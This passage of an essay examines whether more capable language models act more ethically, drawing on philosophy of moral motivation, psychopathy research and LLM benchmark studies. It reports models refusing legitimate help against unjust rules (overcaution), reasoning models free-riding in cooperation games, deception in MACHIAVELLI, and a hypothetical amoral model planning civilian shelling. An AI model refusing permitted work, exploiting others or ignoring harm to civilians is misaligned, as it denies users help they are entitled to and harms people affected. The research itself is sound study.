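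Bostrom thinks his orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. An agent might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts fully. This can look like special pleading, because it would be strange if an agent that could discover almost anything else couldn't grasp moral facts.

But planning gives an agent little reason to look for moral truths, because predicting a revolt requires knowing people's moral beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Some moral realists would say that injustice itself helps explain why people revolt. Even if they are right, a planner who knew how the people were suffering and whom they blamed could probably predict the revolt just as well without deciding whether their treatment was unjust.

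Moral truth might also be very different from what people hope. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point, from a later book, that if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it would have reason to rearrange all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure. In a less extreme case, a model that always followed the moral truth might refuse to help with any war, or approve of an attack that its makers had taught it to refuse.

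### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says in a note that it would not necessarily be easy to give a highly intelligent machine an arbitrary goal. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) complains that people often move from this modest thesis to a much bolder one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship and that machines are therefore extremely unlikely to share human values. The modest thesis doesn't support the bolder one, because knowing that a combination is possible doesn't tell us how likely it is. For example, any healthy child could in principle grow up speaking only Finnish, but nearly every child in Lyon grows up speaking French.

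Language models learn from human writing, so if they have goals, those goals are likely to resemble the ones people write about. In 2012 Bostrom thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The programs in DARPA's dogfighting trials fit that expectation. Lockheed's, for example, learned from a reward for damaging the other aircraft. Language models fit it less well, because they learn a great deal about human values by predicting text, even if nobody intended it.

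Häggström describes a middle position, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent that keeps revising its goals may eventually settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. The agent's starting point might determine which one it reaches. This position lies between the orthogonality thesis, which suggests that the agent could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order, which allows only the goal that moral truth prescribes. If the middle position is correct, training on human text would be important because it affects where a model starts.

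Even so, a model's resemblance to human beings isn't enough to show that reasoning and morality are inseparable. Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. The humane officer and the cruel officer who disagreed about shelling the town are close neighbours there too. A model that resembled a capable and ruthless general would be a counterexample to the inseparability claim, even if it wanted nothing as strange as paperclips. History books, which may be part of a model's training data, describe many such generals. The Mongol armies of the thirteenth century, for example, ran very well organised campaigns and massacred the populations of whole cities.

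The Mongol commanders surely had moral views too, for instance about loyalty and courage, and perhaps every model that learns from human text will also have some moral outlook. But an outlook that permits massacre would not lead a model to refuse an order to shell civilians, and the officials in Washington were worried about refusals.

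## Knowing what is right and being moved by it

On the strong reading of the inseparability claim, a capable model's moral judgement also inclines it to act accordingly. But a model might conclude that shelling the district is wrong, be no more moved by this than by the fact that the district lies north of the river, and write the firing plan anyway. Whether this is possible depends on how judging an act wrong relates to being moved not to do it. Philosophers have argued about that connection in the abstract, and psychologists have looked for people in whom it is weak or missing.

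### The amoralist

Motivational internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists deny this and hold that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a wish to be decent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives an example that both sides have to explain. A woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, and everyone expects her to stop protesting. Internalists say this is because being moved is part of making a moral judgement. Externalists can say that she wanted all along to do what was right and has changed her mind about what that is.

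In *The Refined Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith traces the dispute to three claims that are hard to combine. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact. The second is that people who make these judgements are, other things being equal, motivated to act on them. The third is that motivation requires a desire, which, as Hume held, is distinct from a belief. Externalists reject the second claim.

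David Brink defended externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) by describing the amoralist, who recognises that morality requires something and doesn't care. An internalist may reply that such a person uses "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. Brink thinks we can imagine someone who regards the demands as genuinely moral rather than merely conventional and is still unmoved. Suppose an officer's whole society approves of shelling enemy towns. After thinking about it, he concludes that the shelling is wrong, but he gives the order anyway, without reluctance. When he calls it wrong, he can't mean that the people around him call it wrong, because they call it right.

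Smith answered Brink in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In a remark that Bromwich (2013) quotes, he says that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail. He compares them to someone blind from birth who applies colour words reliably with a device, much like the woman who sorted cloth with an instrument. The officer may use "wrong" fluently without making a moral judgement, just as she may sort cloth reliably without fully understanding "red".

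Smith also argues that externalists give a poor account of good people. If a good man's motives follow his judgements only because he wants to do whatever is right, he helps his friend because helping is right, not because he cares about the friend. Smith calls this motive a fetish. Externalists reply that a good person can have both motives. Sigrun Svavarsdottir adds that a concern for someone may begin with the desire to be moral and later continue without it. These replies seem adequate, and in any case an argument about what good people are like doesn't show that the officer is impossible.

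Smith's version of internalism says that people who judge an act right will be motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, this claim is true by definition and tells us nothing about moral judgement. Smith's fuller account was that judging an act right means believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his 1994 explanation of how reason can criticise our basic desires and proposes a new one.

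Other internalists have weakened the view further to account for cases like this. A woman has helped the sick and poor for 20 years. She still believes she ought to help them, but she feels she has done enough and no longer has any inclination to continue. On "deferred" internalism, her belief is a moral judgement because it is connected to earlier judgements that did move her. On a communal version, a belief is moral only if beliefs of that kind motivate people in the believer's community. A language model with no inclinations of its own might meet this condition if the people whose writing it learned from count as its community.

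None of these theories supplies the motivation that the strong reading needs. Suppose a model explains the case against the shelling and writes the firing plan anyway. An externalist can say that it judged the shelling wrong and wasn't moved, while a strict internalist must say that it never really judged the shelling wrong. Internalism of this kind limits what counts as a moral judgement without giving the model any motivation, and the army gets its plan on either view. Even a judgement that satisfied an internalist might not lead to a refusal, because internalists allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation. A model could be slightly inclined against the shelling and much more strongly inclined to do as the planner asks.

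### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, lack of remorse and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Psychopaths are the most obvious candidates for real amoralists, people who know what is wrong but don't care. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published evidence that psychopaths don't know what is wrong. He gave ten psychopathic offenders and ten others a task designed for children. Even three-year-olds say that pulling someone's hair is wrong whether or not the teacher allows it, while talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it. The psychopaths didn't make this distinction between moral and conventional rules.

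Strangely, however, the psychopaths tended to say mistakenly that breaking *any* rule was wrong even if an authority allowed it, rather than treating hurting people as a mere breach of the rules. Blair thought they were trying to look reformed to improve their chances of release. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that psychopaths might instead regard all rules as moral, and that attempts to replicate the result have only partly supported it.

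Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the task so that offenders would gain nothing by sounding strict. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

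Levy objects that this version of the task no longer asks for the prisoners' own views. They had to work out which acts *other people* would consider wrong regardless of the rules, and an intelligent prisoner could do that without sharing those views. Levy also notes that prisoners who scored higher on the emotional side of psychopathy did worse, which he thinks is to be expected if they have to rely on their own judgement when intelligence isn't enough. This is a good objection, and a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* tried to address it. American online workers with varying levels of psychopathic traits judged moral dilemmas, some saying whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people only misunderstood society's standards, their traits should affect both kinds of answer equally. The results suggested that such people differ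 both in how they understand society's standards and in what they personally accept.

The best-known evidence for the real amoralist comes from *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, which compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. The psychopaths did seem to have muted emotions, since a stressful task raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other two groups but not significantly in theirs. All the men considered 21 dilemmas. In some they could save several people by an impersonal act, as in Denise's trolley case, and in others they had to harm someone directly, as in Frank's. Every group was less willing to cause the direct harms, and the groups did not differ significantly.

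With only 14 psychopaths, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The psychopaths were more willing to act in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where harming someone directly would benefit others, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The study also asked "Would you do it?", which is about what a person would do rather than what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment in which 102 students answered both kinds of question. Those with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they *would* sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Brink's amoralist would answer in much the same way, although the students were imagining what they would do.

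Later results with prisoners have been less clear. Michael Koenigs and three colleagues (2012) compared 24 psychopathic prisoners with 24 others and found the psychopaths more willing to approve of impersonal harms. Psychopaths with little anxiety were also more willing to approve of direct harms that would save more people. But *Rational, emotional, or both* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. An experiment in *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* found no significant relationship between people's psychopathic traits and how wrong they thought it was to harm others in everyday ways.

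These studies suggest that psychopaths differ slightly from other people in their moral judgements and greatly in their behaviour. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports brain scans suggesting that people high in psychopathy rely more on abstract reasoning and general knowledge when they make moral judgements, while other people rely more on emotion. If so, a mind can reach normal moral verdicts with little feeling. A strict internalist can still say that these are not real moral judgements, but that would not reduce the risk of employing a psychopath.

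### Damage to the brain

Brain injuries let researchers study people who had normal moral motives and then apparently lost some of them. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR. He had been a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour along with part of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that links decisions with emotion. His IQ stayed well above average, but he couldn't keep a job, lost his savings in a reckless business venture and divorced twice.

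Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to suggest solutions to social problems, predict the consequences of actions and discuss moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio later wrote that EVR, after listing plenty of good options in one session, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

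Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like this are a "walking counterexample" to internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they seem to make normal moral judgements but lack the usual electrical skin response to emotionally charged material, which she takes as a sign that motivation is missing. Her critics reply that the patients may use moral words only to report what other people consider right, or may be motivated after all. People who suffer this damage as adults rarely become violent, which could mean that their moral judgements still motivate them or that they are following old habits. Roskies wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet done the best tests.

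Their judgements aren't entirely normal either. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to this region. According to Cima and colleagues' summary, the patients judged most cases as other people do, but were more willing to approve of harming someone directly when it would bring large benefits to others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. So the damage may change some moral judgements as well as weakening the motive to act on them.

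The consequences are much worse when the damage happens early in life. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults whose brains were damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and assaulted people, and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned badly about moral dilemmas, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference in a larger group. Patients with early damage were more likely than healthy people to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, while patients with adult damage rejected such acts as healthy people do. The researchers found the same selfish pattern in psychopaths, which is hard to reconcile with Cima's results.

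The difference between early and late damage suggests that people may need certain emotions to learn morality but not to keep it. Similarly, a woman who goes deaf at 40 can still speak, but a child who has never heard speech will find it very hard to learn. EVR's good answers therefore don't show that someone who had never had his feelings could have learned to give the same answers. They show even less about a language model, which learned from what other people wrote and not from its own experience.

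EVR's case also gives the inseparability claim some support. The injury that seems to have weakened his moral motivation also ruined his ability to manage his own affairs, and he would have been a bad general. Many psychopaths in prison are impulsive too, and the seven psychopaths whose IQ Cima's team knew averaged only 82. Perhaps people who don't care about others are usually bad at practical decisions as well.

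But EVR seems to have lost the feelings that help people care about what happens later, including what happens to themselves. A general needs those feelings, or something that does the same job, but could have them without caring about foreign civilians. Studies of prisoners also leave out psychopaths who were never caught. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of psychopathic traits and general mental ability, most of which sampled people outside prison, and found no consistent relationship between the two.

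### People who study ethics for a living

People with healthy brains and ordinary feelings can also differ greatly in how much they know about ethics. If moral understanding by itself made people behave better, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments in the United States. They asked about topics such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. They could check some of the answers, for example against voting records or by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

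The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue, though they held stricter opinions on some. About 60 per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, but 37 per cent said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, about the same proportion as among the other philosophers. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that specialised ethics books were more likely to be missing from university libraries than similar books in other areas of philosophy.

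Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found similar results, except that ethicists both condemned eating meat more strongly than other professors and reported eating less of it.

These surveys compare groups, so they can't show what studying ethics does to any one person. People who worry about their own conduct might be more likely to take up the subject. In an experiment that addresses this problem, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned more than a thousand students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then collected campus restaurant receipts for nearly 500 of them. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and didn't change among the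 others.

So moral arguments can affect what people do, which is some evidence against the view that judgement and conduct are unrelated. But the effect was small, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the class produced it. A student who already dislikes cruelty to animals may change just from hearing how farms treat them, as an externalist would expect. The experiment doesn't show how the same class would affect someone without such feelings.

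### Intelligence and scores for moral reasoning

More intelligent people tend to score higher on tests of moral reasoning. The best-known written test is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. It presents six dilemmas, including the one about stealing the drug. After each, the test-taker reads twelve considerations, such as whether a loving husband would naturally steal for his wife, or what principles should govern how people treat one another, and ranks the four most important. The top choice is worth 4 points, and the others 3, 2 and 1. The main score is the percentage of points given to considerations of principle. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third in every story gets 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, or 60 per cent.

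Rest reported average scores of a little over 40 for university students and about 65 for graduate students in moral philosophy and political science. These differences might reflect moral development, but they might also reflect verbal ability, because the considerations of principle are more abstract. Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (1995) studied this in intellectually gifted adolescents, who score unusually well on the test. They concluded that verbal ability explained the adolescents' advantage, and that researchers had not shown that the test measured anything beyond it.

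Stephen Thoma, Rest and two colleagues replied in 1999 that in other samples the scores still predicted people's opinions on moral and political issues after allowing for verbal ability. Both conclusions could be right, since a test can depend heavily on verbal ability and still measure something else. But predicting people's opinions is different from predicting what they will do when it requires a sacrifice.

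This gives some support to step 3 of the argument, because it suggests that general ability contributes a good deal to analytical moral competence. A model that is very good with language would probably recognise considerations of principle and rank them highly. But this doesn't support the strong reading, since EVR also reasoned well about moral dilemmas.

### Lacking a motive and having no motives

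The studies of psychopaths, brain damage and ethicists show that intelligence and moral knowledge don't guarantee moral conduct in human beings. This refutes the idea that any mind that understands right and wrong must act accordingly. The studies don't establish how often capable language models will behave well, because the people in them were not much like language models. Even the psychopaths, who may not have cared about other people, grew up being praised and blamed and had plenty of desires, such as for money.

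A model that is like the psychopath in this respect has aims that moral considerations don't influence. Such an artificial amoralist might work steadily towards the planner's goal, find another route when something blocks the first one, and treat civilian deaths as irrelevant unless they affect the result.

Alternatively, the idea of motivation may not apply to the model. It might write the firing plan because its training made that plan a likely continuation of the planner's request, just as a different request would have led to a speech against the shelling. Calling such a model indifferent to the civilians would be misleading, since it has no interest in winning the battle either. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, without assuming that it has anything like human motives. They accept that it can be useful to describe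 such a system "as if" it had goals.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar are not surprised that a model's moral understanding fails to predict its conduct, because, as they say in *Beyond Verdicts*, language models are "not integrated individuals". When a person understands what is right but does something else, we look for an explanation, such as a stronger desire, weakness of will or an injury. In a model, understanding and conduct may never have been connected unless post-training connected them.

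The two possibilities should produce different behaviour. Suppose a model adds a warning about civilians to its plan, and an officer deletes it. If the model then raises the matter in another way and suggests a safer route, and does this across many differently worded conversations, it is at least useful to say that it wants to protect the civilians. If the concern disappears when the request is slightly reworded, the model probably has no such stable aim. Even persistence would not prove a motive, because training could produce a persistent habit without one.

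Practical moral competence is only a disposition to act, so an army can test a model for it without settling whether the model has motives. A model with no desire to protect a town could still refuse every request to plan its shelling, and the army would not get the plan.

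## Whether more capable language models are better at ethics

If moral judgement comes from general ability (step 3 of the argument), models that do well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding should also do well on tests of ethics. Researchers have been checking this since about 2020 by giving many models the same tests. The answer depends heavily on whether a test measures a model's knowledge of ethics or its behaviour.

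### The first tests

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and six colleagues released ETHICS, a large collection of short scenarios that most people would judge the same way. A model has to decide, for example, whether an act is clearly wrong or whether an excuse is reasonable. The models of the time got many answers right and many wrong, and larger models generally did better.

But these models had first trained on thousands of similar examples, so they may only have learned which phrases tend to go with "wrong". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues in which models scored better than people on ethics datasets but still made moral mistakes that people rarely make. Albrecht and colleagues could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything that mattered morally.

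In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked models of different sizes questions that invite stereotyped answers, with and without an instruction to avoid bias. Models with at least 22 billion parameters could follow the instruction and give less biased answers. This "moral self-correction" typically improved with model size and with more post-training on human ratings. So larger models were better at being fair when asked, but this doesn't show that they would be fair without the instruction.

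In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety tests directly with general ability. They took many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found the weighted sum of those scores that captured as much as possible of the difference between models. This gave each model a single capability score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation,

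ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on ethics. Then Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship.

Scores on ETHICS correlated closely with capability, but scores on MACHIAVELLI did not. MACHIAVELLI tests conduct in text adventure games, where a player can often gain by deceiving or hurting other characters. The contrast fits the distinction between analytical and practical moral competence, since knowing what people consider wrong seems to be another kind of knowledge, and more capable models know more.

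### Analysing a moral problem

Kilov and colleagues asked for reasoning as well as verdicts, because a verdict reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Six models and a group of ordinary people analysed 12 short cases from earlier studies. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and every model's answers were rated significantly better on at least one.

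The differences were small, however. The researchers gave each model a strength β, with human answers set at 0, such that

probability that a judge prefers the model's answer = *e*^β / (1 + *e*^β)

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best score for spotting relevant features, 0.33, which means a judge would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. But the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers to each case, so a typical person would have done worse.

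Kilov and colleagues ran a second experiment with 12 unpublished cases that buried the important facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten people on the earlier cases but came last on the new ones, where a judge would prefer its answer only 41 per cent of the time (β = −0.35). Twelve cases are too few to tell whether the models did worse because they had seen the earlier, published cases in training or because they are bad at identifying what matters when nobody has already sorted the facts. The results also did not favour stronger reasoners, since OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored no higher than GPT-4o at identifying relevant features in the earlier cases.

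Lazar reports that the weakness disappeared in a later and much larger test. His group generated over 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The models picked out much the same features with and without the distractions. A model with only half a billion parameters did very badly on the cases with distractions. This suggests that the skill improves with general ability but levels off early, although Lazar admits the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

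A model can also notice the morally relevant features of a case and still be swayed by irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

### The dispute over philosophers' rubrics

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for marking models' moral reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric lists the points a good analysis should make and the mistakes it should avoid, and gives each item a weight from −3 to +3. An analysis scores 100 if it makes every point and avoids every mistake. Another language model marks the analyses.

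Chiu and colleagues marked 14 models' reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its answer) on half of the dilemmas. The scores were almost unrelated to general ability. Their correlations with users' preferences and with tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding all lay between −0.245 and 0.216. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was known for its mathematics and coding but met only 27 per cent of the criteria for integrating moral considerations logically. In one dilemma it did not identify the risk that pupils who rely on AI chess tutors may stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments.

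The measured correlation of 0.216 is only weak evidence against step 3, because with 14 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. All the models were also fairly strong, and a narrow range of ability makes a relationship harder to detect. Height helps a lot in basketball, for example, but it doesn't predict well who will score most in a team where everyone is tall. The traces weren't fully comparable either, because companies such as OpenAI tend to publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, whereas the open models show all of it.

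The effect of model size depends on whether the score penalises longer reasoning. Chiu and colleagues tested five model families at several sizes, and the largest model did not get the best main score in any of them. Smaller models may have scored higher because they wrote out more of their reasoning, which gave them more chances to make the right points. On a second score that penalises length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. It's hard to say which ranking is fairer, because the penalty is severe and halves the score of a reasoning trace that is twice as long.

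Zhu and Lazar argue that the test underrates the models because it never gave them the philosophers' task. They asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics each one covered. They compared this with the models' scores for ordinary, open-ended analyses of the same cases:

| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric covered by the model's rubric (%) | Score for open-ended analysis |
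|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The top three models are far more capable than the other four, yet their rubrics cover only about 3 percentage points more of the philosophers' points on average. Their open-ended analyses score about 15 points higher. Small models seem to know most of the relevant moral considerations but lack the ability to bring the right ones together in an answer. If so, general ability contributes to analytical moral competence, and this is easier to see here than in the original test because the models differ much more in strength.

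However, the rubric-writing results probably overstate every model's ability. A long list of general concerns, such as honesty and the effects on other people, will cover many of a philosopher's points without much thought about the case. The models did tend to list more considerations. On 100 cases chosen to favour the humans, the models listed more than twice as many considerations that the humans had missed as the humans listed that the models had missed.

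Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. An older result supports their view that the original scores make the models look worse than they are. To check that the rubrics distinguished good reasoning from bad, Chiu and colleagues had experts write analyses of about 500 words on each of 30 cases. The best of these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

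### Sounding principled

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models have mainly learned to sound moral. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at stage 1 want to avoid punishment, those at stage 4 appeal to law and social order, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had other models assign each answer to a stage. The grading models put 86 per cent of the answers at stage 5 or 6, compared with a typical figure of about 20 per cent for humans.

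Larger models tended to reach slightly higher stages, with a rank correlation of 0.52. But every model's average was between 5 and 6, and one with 8 billion parameters scored higher than one with 32 billion. Because all the models scored close to the maximum, we can't learn much from this test about why some did better than others.

Kasat and colleagues also looked for what they call capability predictors of a model's stage. These were features of the answers' wording, such as length and sentence complexity, rather than scores on tests of reasoning or coding. They report that three of these features predict the stage in one analysis, but that none does so reliably in another. With eight features and only 13 models, they could have detected only a very strong effect. Their study therefore gives little evidence about whether general ability improves moral reasoning.

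They take the models' consistency as a sign of rhetoric, since each model reasons at almost the same stage whatever the dilemma. This is unconvincing, because a person who always reasoned from principles would do the same. The models' choices did vary with the case. Nearly all chose to break the rule in a dilemma about stealing food, and nearly all chose to follow it in one about whether a doctor should tell the truth.

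Some models gave high-minded reasons that didn't fit their choices, which is a better sign of empty rhetoric. This mismatch was greatest in several mid-sized models and smallest in the largest ones with special training in reasoning. Greater ability may help a model choose in line with its stated reasons, but in a story about stolen food, the model is still only writing about somebody else's choice.

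### Helping people to break bad rules

To test practical moral competence, researchers have to see what a model does when someone wants something from it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) assembled 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and automated checks removed unsuitable ones. Some of the rules were fair. The others were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose them, or applied to someone with a good reason to be exempt. One request came from a journalist working under an authoritarian censor.

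Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to models from seven families, in 18 configurations. On average, the models gave usable help with 24.6 per cent of the requests about indefensible rules and 4.2 per cent of those about fair ones. The models therefore distinguished between the two kinds of rule to some extent, but they usually refused or changed the subject. The risk of giving out dangerous information explains only part of this, because the models still withheld help in 59.6 per cent of the cases about indefensible rules where no such information was needed.

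Size and extra reasoning made very little difference within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Its five configurations, from the smallest model to the full-sized one, helped with 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of the requests about indefensible rules. Letting the full-sized model reason before answering lowered its rate from 9.9 to 9.7 per cent.

Companies differed much more. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with 58.0 per cent of requests for help breaking bad rules, but also with 33.5 per cent of those for fair rules. Lazar says that Grok was as undiscriminating as OpenAI's models, only in the opposite direction, though its gap of 24.5 percentage points is slightly larger than the average of about 20. Lazar thinks that Claude and Gemini were noticeably better calibrated, and that the general tendency to refuse comes from post-training, not from any limit on what models can understand.

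The reasons that models gave are more relevant to the inseparability claim than the refusals themselves. In 56.5 per cent of the refusals involving bad rules, the model had discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, though the true figure is lower because human checkers found that the automated judge counted too many of these discussions. When a model discusses the case against a rule and still upholds it, its ability to analyse an ethical question seems separate from its ability to act on that analysis.

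Some of these refusals may reflect the model's judgement about the whole situation, since it has only the user's account and its advice could get the user into trouble. A lawyer might agree that a stranger's landlord is being unfair and still decline to explain how to get round the lease. The model can also discuss whether a rule is bad without concluding that it is. But someone who knew only that GPT-5.4 could reason well about unjust rules would probably expect it to help far more often than it does.

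### Coherent preferences

Coherent preferences could help connect a model's understanding with its conduct. If its preferences change unpredictably from one comparison to the next, knowing what it thinks about one case gives little idea of what it will do in another. In "Incoherent Values?", Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested for coherence by building 100 ladders of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the one before. A ladder might begin with a charity vaccinating ten children and end with it vaccinating a million.

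The researchers then had models choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times for each pair, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. A model with coherent preferences should choose vaccinating a million children over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses vaccinating ten. Lazar defines the score as the share of cases that break this pattern, but he treats a higher score as better, so he presumably means the share that follow it. GLM 4.5 Base, which had received only pretraining, scored 10 per cent, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent.

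The models put the rungs themselves in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. They could identify the better outcomes, but their choices were still sometimes incoherent when they compared those outcomes with something else. Some of the incoherence may be due to chance. If a model picks a statement half the time on average, its rate over 20 choices will often be 11 percentage points higher or lower, which could easily reverse two neighbouring rungs.

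The large gap between the base model and the best models suggests that post-training is responsible for much of the coherence in models' preferences. This isn't proof, because the models may differ in other ways and a base model isn't trained to answer questions. Lazar also noticed that models were more coherent about subjects close to their post-training than about unfamiliar ones. He suspects that the character post-training brings out may fade on unfamiliar subjects, though his group has not yet tested this. If he is right, even a very capable model could have steady views about lying to a friend and erratic ones about an unusual kind of weapon. Lazar stresses that these forced choices are not meant to predict what a model would do in real life.

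### Cooperation games

In 2025 Piedrahita and colleagues studied conduct more directly by having copies of a model play a public goods game with one another. In a simple version of such a game, four players each have 10 coins and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and the players share it equally. If everybody puts in everything, each ends up with 20 coins, and if nobody puts in anything, each keeps 10. But each coin a player puts in returns only half a coin to that player, so someone who keeps all 10 while the other three contribute everything ends up with 25, and the others get 15.

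Piedrahita and colleagues had the models play repeatedly and let them pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary models kept cooperating at a high level. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less and tended to take advantage of the others' contributions. Extra reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model more cooperative, and it may even help the model notice that players lose money on what they contribute.

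Whether this free-riding counts as worse ethics is less clear. A model may assume that the point of a game is to win it, just as a kind person may play Monopoly ruthlessly. But a group of free-riders ends up poorer than a group of cooperators, so the reasoning models weren't serving their own side especially well either. Someone who expected intelligence to lead to decent behaviour would have predicted that the reasoning models would cooperate more and earn more as a group.

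### What right answers can show

Even when more capable models give better answers about ethics, it is hard to know how they reached them. Julia Haas and colleagues raised this problem in a 2026 *Nature* article on evaluating moral competence in language models. A right answer shows good moral performance, but a model might produce it by recognising the moral reasons in a case or by repeating something similar from its training text.

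Kilov and colleagues make a related point with mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their common mistakes, such as thinking that multiplication always makes a number bigger, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. A model that perfectly predicts people's moral verdicts might likewise have no moral understanding.

Most tests don't distinguish the two well. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of a crowd or of experts. All but three used fixed sets of cases, which may have ended up in the training text of later models. Only one study required models to pick out the moral issues themselves from a raw stream of information.

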